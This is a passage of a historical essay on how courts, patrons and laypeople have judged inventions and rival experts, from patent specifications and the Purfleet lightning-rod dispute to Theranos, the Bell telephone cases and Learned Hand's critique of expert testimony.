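French officials were already moving towards the English approach. Belfanti quotes Jean-François de Tolozan, head of the Bureau de commerce, who wrote in 1789 that the English had become superior in the arts by granting privileges to everyone who asked, provided the proposal rested on new principles.

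### From working machine to written text

Biagioli compares Galileo's two lines with the first US Patent Act, passed in 1790. The Act required a specification exact enough to "enable a Workman or other person skilled in the Art" to make or use the invention. Anyone could ask for a copy of the specification, even while the patent was in force. A patent was void if its specification left out part of the truth or contained more than was needed to produce the effect.

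A ruler who granted privileges wanted a working industry in his territory, so he set strict deadlines and had little reason to care how a machine worked. If he wanted others to learn the technique, he could require the inventor to train local workers. The 1790 Act, by contrast, set no deadline for building anything but required a full description, so that the public could use the invention once the patent expired.

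Pennsylvania required partial disclosure in 1780, when it gave Henry Guest a patent for making oil and blubber from materials he had discovered. He had to display in his factory a printed list of the materials, in English and German. He did not have to describe the process, so a competitor who read the list might still have failed to make the oil.

Biagioli suggests that the specification became a legal requirement because royal subjects had become citizens, and a democratic government could defend a temporary monopoly only as a bargain with the public. The timing fits the United States and also France, which passed a similar law in 1791. It fits England less well. Belfanti notes that specifications had become normal there by 1734, although applicants decided how much detail to give.

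The written specification allowed others to rebuild an invention but did not require anyone to do so. In 1841 an American court held that a machine could count as "reduced to practice" if the inventor had described it well enough for others to make and use it. An inventor could therefore patent a machine he had never built, whereas the old rules had required Galileo to put his pump to work.

### Could a workman build it?

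In England the courts checked specifications. John Liardet, a Swiss clergyman, had patented a cement for covering the outside of buildings, and the architects Robert and James Adam had bought an interest in it. They sued a rival, John Johnson, and two juries heard the case in 1778. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, told the jurors that a specification had to teach a skilled craftsman to make the invention as well as the patentee could. Belfanti counts this among the decisions that made the specification a patentee's main support in court.

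Both juries found for Liardet. Jurors who knew nothing about cement could answer Mansfield's question, because they did not need to know why oil and sand set hard, only whether a plasterer who followed the text would get the same product. They were not deciding whether the cement was good. Robert Adam had used it on the front of Kenwood, Mansfield's own house near London, where it soon began to decay.

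Richard Arkwright's patent shows the opposite result, since his specification failed even though his machines worked. In 1775 he patented a set of machines for preparing cotton for spinning, but a jury rejected the patent in 1781 because the specification was too obscure. One item in it was a hammer for beating flax and hemp, which was of no use for cotton. In a pamphlet the following year, Arkwright admitted that he had left out details on purpose and said he had wanted to keep the invention from foreigners.

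A second jury upheld Arkwright's patent in February 1785. The Crown then brought an action to cancel it, and in June a third jury heard workmen and engineers disagree about whether anyone could build the machines from the patent's text. The jurors also had to decide whether the inventions were new and whether they were Arkwright's own. They found against him, and he lost the patent.

Arkwright lost because he had not adequately disclosed how to build his machines, not because they didn't work. His mills were full of working ones. Two juries had reached opposite conclusions about the same specification within five months, which suggests that testimony was a poor substitute for trying to build the machines from it. A workman who had already seen them could fill gaps in the text from memory and honestly believe he was following it. The court could have given copies of the specification to three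 machine-makers who had never been inside a cotton mill and asked each to build the machines.

### Refusing to look

In 1775 the Académie des sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or solutions to three old geometrical problems, including squaring the circle. It explained that perpetual motion was impossible and that the search had ruined families. Mechanics who might have done useful work had wasted their money and talent on it.

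A low prior probability also makes examination less useful. Suppose that one such machine in a million is genuine, and that a careful inspection passes 90% of genuine machines and 1% of the others. A machine that passes still has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being genuine. Its examiners should conclude that they have probably failed to detect a trick, as Karl of Hesse-Kassel should have concluded about Bessler's wheel.

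But the one-in-a-million figure is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and the Académie had recently trusted a mistaken theory. In 1772 three of its members, including Lavoisier, reported on a stone that witnesses had seen fall from the sky four years earlier. They concluded that it was an ordinary stone, perhaps struck by lightning, but it was a meteorite. Because they had published their analysis, other people could at least dispute it, which they can't do when an institution refuses to open a submission.

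A blanket rule can also exclude machines that break no law of physics. Cox's clock, which ran on changes in air pressure, was one. In 1903 the English physicist Robert Strutt built another, in which radium charged two thin gold leaves. The leaves spread apart, touched the sides of the vessel, lost their charge and fell back together, repeatedly and without winding. The radium would have kept them moving for centuries. An examiner in 1890 would have had no theory to explain where the energy came from.

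The US Patent Office has a less drastic rule. It once asked for models of most inventions, but Biagioli notes that since 1870 the law has allowed them only in special cases. Perpetual motion is the standard example. An examiner can demand a working model, so Strutt could have answered by presenting his device. Under this rule the inventor still pays for the proof, and is usually the only person who thinks it worth the money.

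The case of Joseph Newman of Mississippi tested this approach. In 1979 he applied for a patent on a device made of magnets and copper wire that supposedly produced more energy than it took in. He denied that it was a perpetual motion machine and said that it turned some of its own mass into energy. The Patent Office refused the application, and he sued. Engineers and scientists gave statements supporting him, and in 1984 a court-appointed expert, a former head of the Patent Office, found the evidence in his favour overwhelming.

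The judge did not accept this and ordered Newman to hand the device over to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. In June 1986 the Bureau reported that the device put out less power than it took in under every condition tested. Newman objected that the engineers had grounded the device, which he said drained away its output. An appeals court upheld the refusal of the patent in 1989.

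The Bureau compared the device's input power with its output power, so it could test the device without settling whether copper could turn into energy. A patron could likewise test a transmutation by weighing the gold before and after. The measurement needed care because the current came in bursts. A circuit that takes 1 ampere at 100 volts for a tenth of the time, with both at zero otherwise, uses 10 watts on average. Someone who multiplies the average voltage (10 volts) by the average current (0.1 ampere) gets 1 watt, and may overestimate the device's efficiency tenfold.

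Newman could have avoided the problem of meters. A device that produced more electricity than it used could have kept its own battery charged while also lighting a lamp. If it had kept the lamp lit for much longer than the battery alone could, the Bureau would have had reason to look for hidden power sources, and then to build a second device from Newman's description.

### What the text leaves out

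Even an honest specification may leave out something that its author does without thinking. Mansfield had once thrown out a patent for steel trusses, which support a rupture, because the inventor had not mentioned that he rubbed the steel with tallow when he tempered it. That step was easy to describe once someone had noticed it was missing. Stevin's son Hendrik described a harder case when he explained why so few people used his father's mills, despite all the certificates. He wrote that nobody else seemed able to make such good cogs and staves. The notes in Stevin's *Works* give the number, thickness and even slope of the cogs, but a millwright still had to cut them well enough to survive years of wind.

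If a copy fails, the judge should therefore let the inventor train the builder, then have the builder try again without the inventor present. The inventor may teach a trick along with the skill, which would bring back some secrecy, but the builder can say afterwards what he was taught.

The public has often given a patent more weight than the officials who granted it did. Belfanti describes how patents in England and France attracted more speculators than inventors in the decades around 1700, and how promoters used them in the schemes that collapsed in the financial bubbles. English officials had not tested those inventions, but an investor who saw a royal grant could easily assume they had. In 1844 France required patentees who advertised their patents to add the words *sans garantie du gouvernement*, "without government guarantee". Manufacturers soon shortened the warning to "S.G.D.G.",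 and some buyers took the letters for a mark of quality.

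## Choosing experts when one cannot judge their reasons

A buyer who took the letters S.G.D.G. for a mark of quality was trusting officials who had never examined the invention. He could have asked someone who understood it, but a person who cannot assess an invention may be equally unable to assess an adviser. Leibniz and 's Gravesande, who were among the most learned men in Europe, both supported Bessler. Elf's managers overruled their geologists, who were right about the Zululand well.

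### Relying on other people's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues that a layman can be justified in believing something without evidence of his own, provided he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He may not understand those reasons, but he can still find out whether the expert has done the necessary research.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. If it were irrational to rely on other people's work, even the authors could not rationally believe their own paper. And the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would become, since each person could check a smaller share of them.

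Hardwig concludes that a layman should usually defer to experts instead of making up his own mind, because even a lesser expert is likely to do better than he would. But he admits that someone who cannot follow a doctor's reasoning can spot only the more obvious quacks. The patient can ask other doctors about the first, but then has to trust them, and the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layman must either suspend belief or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

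In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts deserve this much trust. He cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, and that they have much the same biases. This objection is stronger in fields where experts are slow to learn whether they were right. An assayer can discover his mistakes by repeating the assay, but someone who recommends lightning rods may wait decades for a strike that shows whether his advice was good.

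### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Hardwig about a layman's ability to choose between two experts. He suggests looking at the two experts' arguments, appraisals of their competence, their interests, their track records and whether other experts agree with them.

A layman usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but he can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise. A quick, smooth answer is weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give one too. A layman can also consult appraisals by people in the field, including degrees and licences, which record that they once found the expert competent.

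An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layman can check some of an expert's past answers without being an expert himself, because they become easy to check later. Most people cannot calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses has shown laymen that she knows something, and she can then vouch for other astronomers.

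### When a second opinion adds nothing

Agreement among experts is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose that 1 invention in 20 is genuine, and that an adviser endorses 80% of genuine inventions and 20% of false ones. His endorsement raises the chance that an invention is genuine from 5% to 17%. The value of a second endorsement depends on how the second adviser reached it.

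| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the invention is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the invention separately | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Reads the first report and looks for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 24% |
| Usually defers to the first adviser | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 100% | 100% | 17% |

A second adviser's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how often he agrees with the first adviser when the first is right, divided by how often he agrees when the first is wrong. If these rates are equal, the odds stay the same. Goldman points out that this can happen even if the second adviser is not a slavish follower. He may often disagree with the first, but if he agrees just as often when the first is wrong, his agreement adds no evidence, and neither would that of ten more advisers like him.

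By the same reasoning, a judge should not simply count the experts on each side, because a small group who worked separately can provide more evidence than a large group who all learned their opinion from one teacher. A judge can also make advisers more independent by asking each one before they hear the others' answers, as a prince could with two assayers.

### Gunpowder at Purfleet

In 1772 the Board of Ordnance, which supplied the British forces with weapons, asked the Royal Society how to protect five gunpowder magazines at Purfleet, on the Thames, from lightning. Lightning had recently blown up a magazine at Brescia in Italy and destroyed much of the town. The Society's committee included Benjamin Franklin, who had invented the lightning rod 20 years earlier.

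Franklin, Wilson and colleagues, in *A Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, recommended iron rods that rose ten feet above the roofs, ended in sharp copper points and ran down to wells holding at least four feet of water. They wrote that such rods had succeeded for nearly twenty years "in all the instances that have come to our knowledge". They did not say how often lightning had struck those buildings, and a rod seems to work on any building that lightning never strikes.

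One member, the painter and electrical experimenter Benjamin Wilson, dissented only on the shape of the conductors' tips. He agreed that the magazines needed conductors, but he wanted blunt tips because he thought that points attracted lightning.

On 15 May 1777 lightning hit the house at Purfleet where the Board met, which had a pointed rod on its roof. It struck an iron cramp in a corner of the parapet, 46 feet from the tip of the rod, and knocked off some stone and a brick. *Sundry Papers Relative to an Accident from Lightning at Purfleet*, by Watson, Cavendish and colleagues, contains the report of four Fellows of the Society who inspected the damage. They found that the lightning had crossed seven inches of masonry to reach the lead of the gutter, which had carried it safely to the ground. They concluded that the metal had prevented worse damage.

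Wilson replied that Franklin had said buildings with metal roofs and spouts down to the ground "are never hurt by lightning". Franklin had been wrong about this, but the strike could not show that points were worse than knobs, because nobody knew what would have happened to the same house with a knob on its roof. The strike did not fit Wilson's own theory very well either, since the lightning had apparently struck 46 feet from the point. He later suggested that it had hit the point first and that the damage at the corner was a side effect, although the inspectors had found no mark on the rod.

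### An artificial thundercloud

Wilson persuaded George III and the Board to support a much larger experiment in the Pantheon, a set of grand assembly rooms in London. According to History Today's *Knobs or Points?*, he put on a spectacular display there for the king and a few courtiers.

He made a model cloud by joining 120 drums into a cylinder 155 feet long, covering it with tinfoil, hanging it on silk lines and charging it with an electrical machine. A wooden model of the house at Purfleet, one thirty-sixth of full size, slid beneath one end. A spark jumped to the model from nearly five inches away when it carried a pointed rod, but none did when it carried a rounded rod of the same length.

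Some people objected that thunderclouds do not always move, so Wilson also tested the model standing still. He placed a second, smaller conductor between the cylinder and the model, leaving a gap for the charge to jump. In six trials on different days, the point drew a spark from 2 to 6½ inches away, and the rounded end from less than an inch.

These experiments showed that a point could draw a spark from farther away than a knob. But when Wilson closed the gap between the two conductors and kept the model still, the rounded end drew a spark from a considerable distance, and the point drew little or none even when it almost touched the conductor. Wilson reported this result but dismissed the arrangement as less like nature. The Board needed to know whether a thundercloud behaved more like the first arrangement or the second, and the king could not find that out by watching sparks.

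The model was also badly out of proportion. At one thirty-sixth of full size, a gap of five inches represents 15 feet. A cloud 3,000 feet above the real house should have hung 83 feet above the model.

Even if points drew lightning from farther away, that did not make them worse. Wilson counted a strike on the rod as a failure, but someone who wanted the rod to catch lightning that would otherwise hit the roof would have counted it as a success. The same spark could therefore support either side's case.

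In March 1778 a committee of nine Fellows called Wilson's experiments "inconclusive" and recommended adding more rods, "as acutely pointed as possible". Their report did not explain what was wrong with the experiments. Five of the nine had already signed one of the earlier reports on Purfleet. One of the five, William Henley, had also presented the Society in 1773 with his own comparison of pointed and blunt rods, which *Experiments concerning the different Efficacy of pointed and blunted Rods* describes.

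### The king's knobs

By then Britain was at war with its American colonies, and Franklin was representing them in Paris. People had come to associate pointed rods with the rebels, and George III replaced his with knobs. *Points or knobs on lightning rods* (Little, 2007) quotes the historian J. D. Bernal, who dated the change to 1780 and placed it at Kew Palace. But Franklin wrote in October 1777 that the change mattered little to him, so the king had probably replaced the rods on at least one palace by then.

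According to a popular story, the king pressed the Society's president, Sir John Pringle, to change its advice, and Pringle answered that he could not change the laws of nature. The exchange may be invented, but Pringle did sign the 1778 report in favour of points.

Franklin's politics would have been relevant only if they had given him a reason to mislead the Board about lightning. He had recommended pointed rods in 1772, three years before the war began, in a report that Cavendish and Watson also signed. The Board had a better reason to be cautious about his advice, since he was judging his own invention. Wilson's advice called for similar caution, because he had been arguing against pointed rods in print since 1764. Lay judges elsewhere also had to choose between rival electricians, as in the French lawsuit over a lightning rod at Saint-Omer.

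### What lightning preferred

Moore, Aulich and Rison set up sharp and blunt rods near one another and waited for storms (*Responses of Lightning Rods to Nearby Lightning*, 2001). Over eight years, lightning hit 12 blunt rods and none of the sharp ones. If each strike had been equally likely to hit either shape, the chance of all 12 hitting blunt rods would have been 1 in 4,096. The researchers think that a sharp tip leaks electricity into the air and that the electric field around it weakens quickly with distance, so it is worse at catching lightning. New Mexico Tech, where Moore worked, said in 2010 that most lightning rods made in the United States were by then blunt.

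George III's choice therefore looks better than the Society's, but Wilson's reason for it was wrong. Wilson recommended knobs because he expected lightning to hit them less often. Franklin had correctly predicted that a knob would draw a full stroke from farther away than a point would, but still recommended points. The modern rods were also only moderately blunt, with tips half an inch to an inch across, whereas the rounded end on Wilson's model represented a ball 11 inches wide.

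For a gunpowder store, the shape of a lightning conductor's tip probably mattered less than an unbroken metal path to the ground. *The Acts of God Committee*, from the University of St Andrews, describes how Fellows visited St Paul's Cathedral after a lightning strike in 1773 and found that the conductors they had recommended were rusted and had gaps.

### Borrowed prestige at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the American company Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors at various times included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defence secretary, William Perry; and a retired general, James Mattis.

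These men were experts in diplomacy and defence. They could judge how convincingly Holmes described her plans, but not whether her machines measured potassium correctly. Their agreement was not independent either, since Shultz had introduced her to several of the others, who were his colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The board also included doctors, but they could not check the accuracy of the blood tests just by attending board meetings.

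The pharmacy chain Walgreens did ask the right kind of expert. In 2010 specialists at Johns Hopkins University gave it a favourable opinion of Theranos's technology, but they had only met Holmes and looked at data the company supplied. They were not given a machine to test. Holmes also showed investors a favourable report with the logo of the drug company Pfizer, but Theranos had written the report and she had added the logo herself. Pfizer's own reviewer had advised against working with Theranos, so an investor could have found out that the endorsement was false by calling Pfizer.

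Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Shultz's grandson Tyler, discovered that the machines gave unreliable results. American laboratories must analyse samples from outside programmes without knowing the correct values, which is a form of hidden-answer test. In 2014 Theranos staff ran some of these samples on both the company's machines and ordinary commercial ones, and several results differed. The company reported the results from the commercial machines. Tyler warned his grandfather, who did not believe him.

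In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of the tests it sold. Cheung had written to federal regulators, and their inspectors found serious faults in the laboratory. In 2016 Theranos withdrew two years of results from its machines, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

### Which evidence would have helped

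| Evidence | Purfleet in 1778 | Theranos in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Wilson described 50 experiments, and the committee dismissed them in a sentence | The company kept its methods secret |
| Agreement | Five of the nine Fellows had already taken a side | One director had recruited several others |
| Credentials | Wilson was a Fellow too | Most of the directors' were in other fields |
| Interests | Both sides had reputations to defend | The directors stood to gain if the company succeeded |
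| Track record | One strike that the metal had carried safely, and no comparison of tips | No published comparison with ordinary laboratories |

At Purfleet, a layman who followed Goldman's advice about arguments might well have preferred Wilson, who at least tried to answer his critics. The most useful evidence was that both sides agreed the magazines needed conductors. Wilson was looking for faults in the committee's plan, so his agreement was stronger evidence than another signature from one of Franklin's allies. The Board could safely have spent its money on good metal connections and treated the tips as an open question.

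The Board could also have put points on some of its buildings and knobs on others, and recorded the strikes. But if lightning hit Purfleet once every five years, 12 strikes would have taken 60 years, so the Board would have needed to include many other sites.

A Theranos investor could have learned more from Goldman's criteria. He could have seen that the directors' credentials were in the wrong field, and asked who had tested the machines without the company's help. He could also have created a small track record himself by sending volunteers to give blood at Theranos and at an ordinary laboratory on the same day. Researchers did this with 60 healthy adults in 2015 and found that Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other laboratories.

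## Courts: opposing experts before lay judges

Courts have used an adversarial procedure to decide technical disputes that neither the judge nor the jurors could have investigated themselves. The judge hears from those defending a claim and from an opponent who wants it to fail and has hired experts to look for mistakes in it. Theranos's investors, by contrast, heard mostly from people who wanted the company to succeed.

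Suppose an engineer's report rests on 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one. If she picks a step at random, she has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the mistake. If the other side's engineer has already found it, he can point it out and she can spend all her time on that step. Cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, also reduces how much the judge has to examine. A good cross-examiner gets the witness to concede whatever is not really in dispute. One or two points remain, and with luck a layman can decide them, as when the case depends on whether someone took a measurement before or after a repair.

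The judge still has to understand the step that the experts end up disputing. The opponent must also be good enough to find the mistake, and he may prefer to attack a sound step that he can easily make look doubtful.

### A sword on the chimney

In May 1780 Charles Dominique de Vissery, a wealthy lawyer and amateur physicist, put a lightning rod on his house at Saint-Omer in northern France. *Les plaidoyers prononcés devant le Conseil d'Artois*, an edition of Robespierre's early court cases, describes the rod, which had a gilded sword blade as its tip. Below the blade, an iron bar led into a tin pipe that ran 57 feet down the wall of the house next door, and a chain led from the pipe into a well.

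A woman who had fought several lawsuits with Vissery over a shared wall organised a petition, which five or six neighbours signed. They complained that the machine would bring lightning down on the whole neighbourhood. As proof they cited the death of the scientist Bernoulli, but Vissery's side said he had died of an illness.

On 14 June the town's aldermen gave Vissery 24 hours to remove the rod, without hearing him first. He demanded a hearing, but afterwards they ordered him to take it down at once. People who had ignored the rod for weeks now gathered outside his house, and some talked of shooting at it or setting fire to the building. Vissery took down the sword blade and quietly put up a shorter point.

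Vissery appealed to the Council of Artois, the provincial high court at Arras. A lawyer and physicist named Buissart wrote to scientists for him and prepared a 96-page brief. The Dijon Academy examined a drawing and a notarised description and reported that Vissery had built the lightning rod properly. To speak in court, Vissery chose a 25-year-old lawyer named Maximilien Robespierre, who ten years later was one of the leaders of the Terror.

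The court heard the case in May 1783. Vissery dropped his claims against the neighbours, so Robespierre faced only the king's advocate, Foacier de Ruzé. The advocate doubted that lightning rods were much use, questioned whether Vissery had built his correctly, and asked the judges to consult an academy before they decided.

According to Riskin's *The Lawyer and the Lightning Rod* (1999), the main problem in the case was how scientific authority should relate to legal authority. Robespierre argued that judges did not have to defer to scientists and had only to consider the facts, which required no expertise.

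He accepted that a new discovery raises questions only scientists can answer. But once experience has shown that it works, he said, anyone with eyes and common sense can see its benefits. When quinine bark first arrived from America, the judges in Paris had needed doctors to tell them whether it was safe, but by 1783 no court would have asked. He conceded that if Vissery's rod had been the first in the world, the judges would have had to consult an academy.

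On 31 May the court allowed Vissery to put the rod back, though he had to pay his own costs. He reinstalled it in July, and people threw stones at his windows. Two townsmen challenged the decision and lost in April 1784, less than three months before Vissery died.

### Which facts needed no theory

Some of Robespierre's facts were as plain as he said. In September 1779 a lightning stroke at Mannheim destroyed a chimney on the theatre and also hit a house with a lightning rod. Officers standing opposite saw fire run down the rod into the ground. The house was undamaged, and a roofer later brought down the rod's melted, bent tip. In another storm, Captain Cook's ship, with a chain running from its mast into the sea, came through safely, while a nearby Dutch ship without one lost its mainmast. Each example compares a protected case with an unprotected one, as with the pope's two poisoned prisoners.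 That is not much evidence, but a judge can follow it without knowing what electricity is.

Other facts meant little without theory. Lecturers used to put gunpowder in a toy house and send a spark through the house, which blew up unless a metal chain carried the spark away. A judge had to believe that a spark from a jar behaves like lightning, and that a toy house behaves like a real one, to learn anything about Saint-Omer from this demonstration.

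Robespierre spent much of his time naming people who owned lightning rods, among them Voltaire and Catherine the Great. He argued that so many governments would not have put rods on their gunpowder stores without asking scientists. That may be true, but it meant the judges were still relying on experts, at second hand. He also challenged his opponents to name one known physicist who did not approve of the rods. They could have named Jean-Paul Marat, another future revolutionary. *Flash Mob* (Duong, 2017) notes that Marat published a study of electricity in 1782, and the editor of Robespierre's cases lists it among the works that condemned lightning rods.

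When the king's advocate cited three cases in which rods had apparently failed, Robespierre explained them away with physics. In Kent, lightning had struck the end of a house opposite its rod. Robespierre answered that the lightning had not come within the rod's sphere of action. Earlier in the speech, he had told the judges they did not need to know how far this sphere extended, so he could have explained any miss the same way. In Philadelphia, sparks had flown from the foot of a rod and its owner had felt a shock. Robespierre said this was not a real lightning rod because it ended in dry earth instead of water.

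In the third case, lightning had melted a wire between two iron bars and jumped to a nearby gun. Robespierre said the wire had been too thin. Yet he later told the judges that a mere wire from the roof to a well would carry off the strongest stroke. He quoted Franklin, who thought a thin wire could conduct one stroke even if the stroke destroyed it, but this did not explain why the lightning had jumped to the gun. An alert opponent could have pointed out this difficulty to the judges without teaching them any physics.

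The neighbours could have accepted that the rod protected Vissery's house and still feared that it endangered theirs. To answer them, someone would have had to compare how often lightning struck houses next to a rod with how often it struck other houses. Robespierre gave no figures and could only repeat Franklin's statement that lightning hardly ever struck buildings in America now that rods were common there.

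The court probably reached the right result. But Robespierre's argument works only for an invention that many people have already tried, and most of the judges in this history had to decide before the invention had been tried that widely.

### Smeaton and the harbour

While Vissery's appeal was pending, English judges faced a case in which the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about why a harbour had silted up. Sir Martin Folkes owned an embankment that kept the sea off marshland near Wells, in Norfolk. After it was built in 1758, the harbour at Wells filled with silt. The harbour's commissioners blamed the bank because it kept out tidal water that had once flowed back through the channel and washed away the sand.

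Folkes's main expert was John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer in Britain, who thought the bank had made no noticeable difference. Folkes's side also pointed out that other harbours on the same coast, without such banks, had begun to fill up at about the same time. Although jurors could not test Smeaton's reasoning about tides and sand, they could weigh that comparison themselves.

At a trial in July 1782 the judge would not let the jury hear Smeaton's opinion, because witnesses were supposed to report only what they had seen, and Folkes lost. That November Lord Mansfield ruled in *Folkes v Chadd* that in "matters of science" the court should hear the opinions of "men of science". Nobody had seen the bank fill the harbour, so whether it had done so could only be a matter of opinion.

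The ruling allowed Smeaton to be heard, but Folkes did not win the case. Aizenman's *Persons of Skill and Matters of Opinion* lists five hearings between August 1781 and November 1783. Folkes won the first and third and lost the other three.

Historians disagree about what Mansfield expected of such witnesses. Tal Golan argues that he trusted Smeaton as a gentleman whose honour bound him to tell the truth, whoever was paying him. Aizenman replies that English courts were already highly partisan, and that by 1777 they tacitly accepted hired experts in patent cases like Arkwright's later ones. Once one side hired a famous scientist, the other needed one too, and both looked for people who could sway a jury. Mansfield mentioned perjury as a check on dishonest experts, but it is much harder to convict someone of lying about an opinion than about a fact.

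### Whether the telephone could talk

In the 1880s American judges turned a dispute about electrical signalling into questions they could largely answer without electrical expertise. Alexander Graham Bell had received his telephone patent on 7 March 1876, and his company fought about 600 lawsuits over its patents. His opponents argued that others had invented the telephone first.

One candidate was Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher who had built an instrument he called a telephone in 1861. Sound made a membrane vibrate, which opened and closed an electrical circuit. If a singer held a note of 200 vibrations a second, the current stopped and started 200 times a second, and the listener heard the pitch. But "ah" and "ee" sung on that note interrupt the current at the same rate. They differ in the shape of each vibration, which a current that is only on or off cannot carry. Bell's patent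 instead claimed a current that rose and fell in the same pattern as the vibrations in the air.

The judges could ask whether Reis's instrument transmitted speech when someone used it as he had directed, so they did not have to settle the technical question themselves. Herbert Casson's *The History of the Telephone* (1910) reports that Bell's opponents brought one into court, where it squeaked but did not transmit speech, and that one of their lawyers said it could speak but wouldn't.

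The other main candidate was Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic. Dozens of his neighbours testified that they had heard speech through his instruments years before Bell's patent. Those instruments survived only in pieces, so his side built copies. The first copies largely failed. Later ones transmitted speech, but the Supreme Court found that they were neither made nor used in the same way as the originals.

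In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent by four votes to three. "To follow Reis is to fail," Chief Justice Waite wrote, "but to follow Bell is to succeed." The three dissenters thought that so many witnesses for Drawbaugh could not all be wrong. By then the justices were disagreeing about old memories and rebuilt machines, which they could judge as well as anyone.

The squeak from Reis's instrument in court showed that the people operating it that day could not make it speak, but not that it was incapable of speech. In 1947 engineers at the British company Standard Telephones and Cables tested one and found that it could transmit speech of good quality, though faintly. It probably did so when its contacts touched so lightly that the current varied without stopping. This hardly helps Reis's claim to Bell's invention, because he had described a circuit that opened and closed.

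### Hand's objection

Many technical disputes cannot be settled by switching on a machine. In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later one of the most respected American judges, wrote an article about experts who contradict each other in court. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) quotes his central question, which was how jurors could choose between experts who each relied on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". The court had called the experts because the jurors were not competent to answer the technical question, yet the jurors still had to decide which expert was right.

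Hand thought an expert's job was to supply general truths, such as how much arsenic kills a person, which the jurors could then apply to the facts of the case. Cross-examination can show that a witness is careless or has changed his story, but if two careful chemists disagree about the fatal dose, the jurors have no experience of their own to help them decide who is right.

Courts had once used expert knowledge in other ways, by choosing jurors with experience of the subject or by calling in skilled people to advise the court. Hand proposed a return to something like the second method. A single expert or a board, called by neither side, would advise the jury on general truths, and the jurors would still decide what had happened.

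In 1911 Learned Hand, by then a federal judge, had to decide whether one drug company had infringed another's patents on purified adrenaline. He ruled largely for the patents' owner, then complained that the law let a man without "even the rudiments of chemistry" decide such questions. He admired the German courts, which called on judges with technical training.

An adviser who works for neither side can still be wrong. The court's neutral expert in the Newman case sided with the inventor of the energy machine. A court that appoints an adviser should therefore let both sides cross-examine him to look for mistakes. American federal judges may appoint experts but rarely do. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging reported that only about one in five had ever done so. More recently, Faigman's *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* proposed peer review, the checking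 of scientific work by other specialists, to help judges with science.

### Is a layman's choice ever justified?

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer turned Hand's complaint into a more general argument in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He considered four ways a layman might choose between experts.

A lay judge lacks the training to evaluate the experts' science himself. He can check whether each expert's account is consistent, but two consistent accounts can still contradict each other. He can watch how the witnesses behave, but a confident manner shows little about whether someone is right, and lawyers can coach it. He can also compare their credentials, but the two experts may have equally good ones, and he would need expertise to know which credentials matter.

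Brewer concluded that a layman who chooses in these ways may be right, but only by luck. He thought this was unfair to the losing party, who is entitled to a decision made for good reasons. He proposed giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

Saks (2023) similarly doubts deciding by the witnesses' apparent credibility, which he calls "more of an illusion than a solution". But Goldman's criteria also include an expert's interests and track record, which are not among Brewer's four methods. Brewer also treats the methods mostly one at a time. A juror may learn little from one witness's better credentials, but rather more if that witness also conceded the weak points in his case and the other got a simple date wrong.

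*The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process* (Beecher-Monas, 2000) argues that many judges ignore the science when they decide which evidence to admit, and offers them a primer on how to assess it. The primer is most useful when an expert has made a common mistake, such as leaving out a control group, and less useful when two competent scientists disagree.

In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes asking jurors whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of whether the drug causes it. Jurors could answer that from surveys or review articles, and a lone dissenter with an impressive manner would count for much less. Under this rule, the judges at Arras would have had to ask what most physicists thought about lightning rods, which is roughly what Robespierre told them to do. But the rule offers little help when an invention is so new that specialists have not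 yet formed a view, and it would have worked against the witnesses who saw a stone fall from the sky.

### What the numbers can show

Since 1993 American federal judges have had to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. As Hans and Saks point out, judges without expertise now screen expert evidence for jurors who also lack it. In 1995 an appeals judge admitted that he and his colleagues were "certainly no match for any of the witnesses" whose testimony they were reviewing.

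Kimberly Moore, who later became a judge on the American appeals court for patents, found in 2001 that the court had rejected trial judges' reading of a patent's claims in 33% of the cases it reviewed. This figure does not measure how often trial judges were wrong, because the losing side chooses which decisions to appeal and appeals judges make mistakes too.

Two hypothetical courts show how misleading the figure can be. Each decides 1,000 cases, and the losers appeal 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. The first court's appeals judges review everything afresh and overturn 80% of the wrong decisions that reach them and 10% of the right ones. The second court's appeals judges defer to the jury and overturn only 20% of the wrong decisions that reach them and 2% of the right ones.

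| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals | 240 | 320 |
| Reversals | 66 | 39 |
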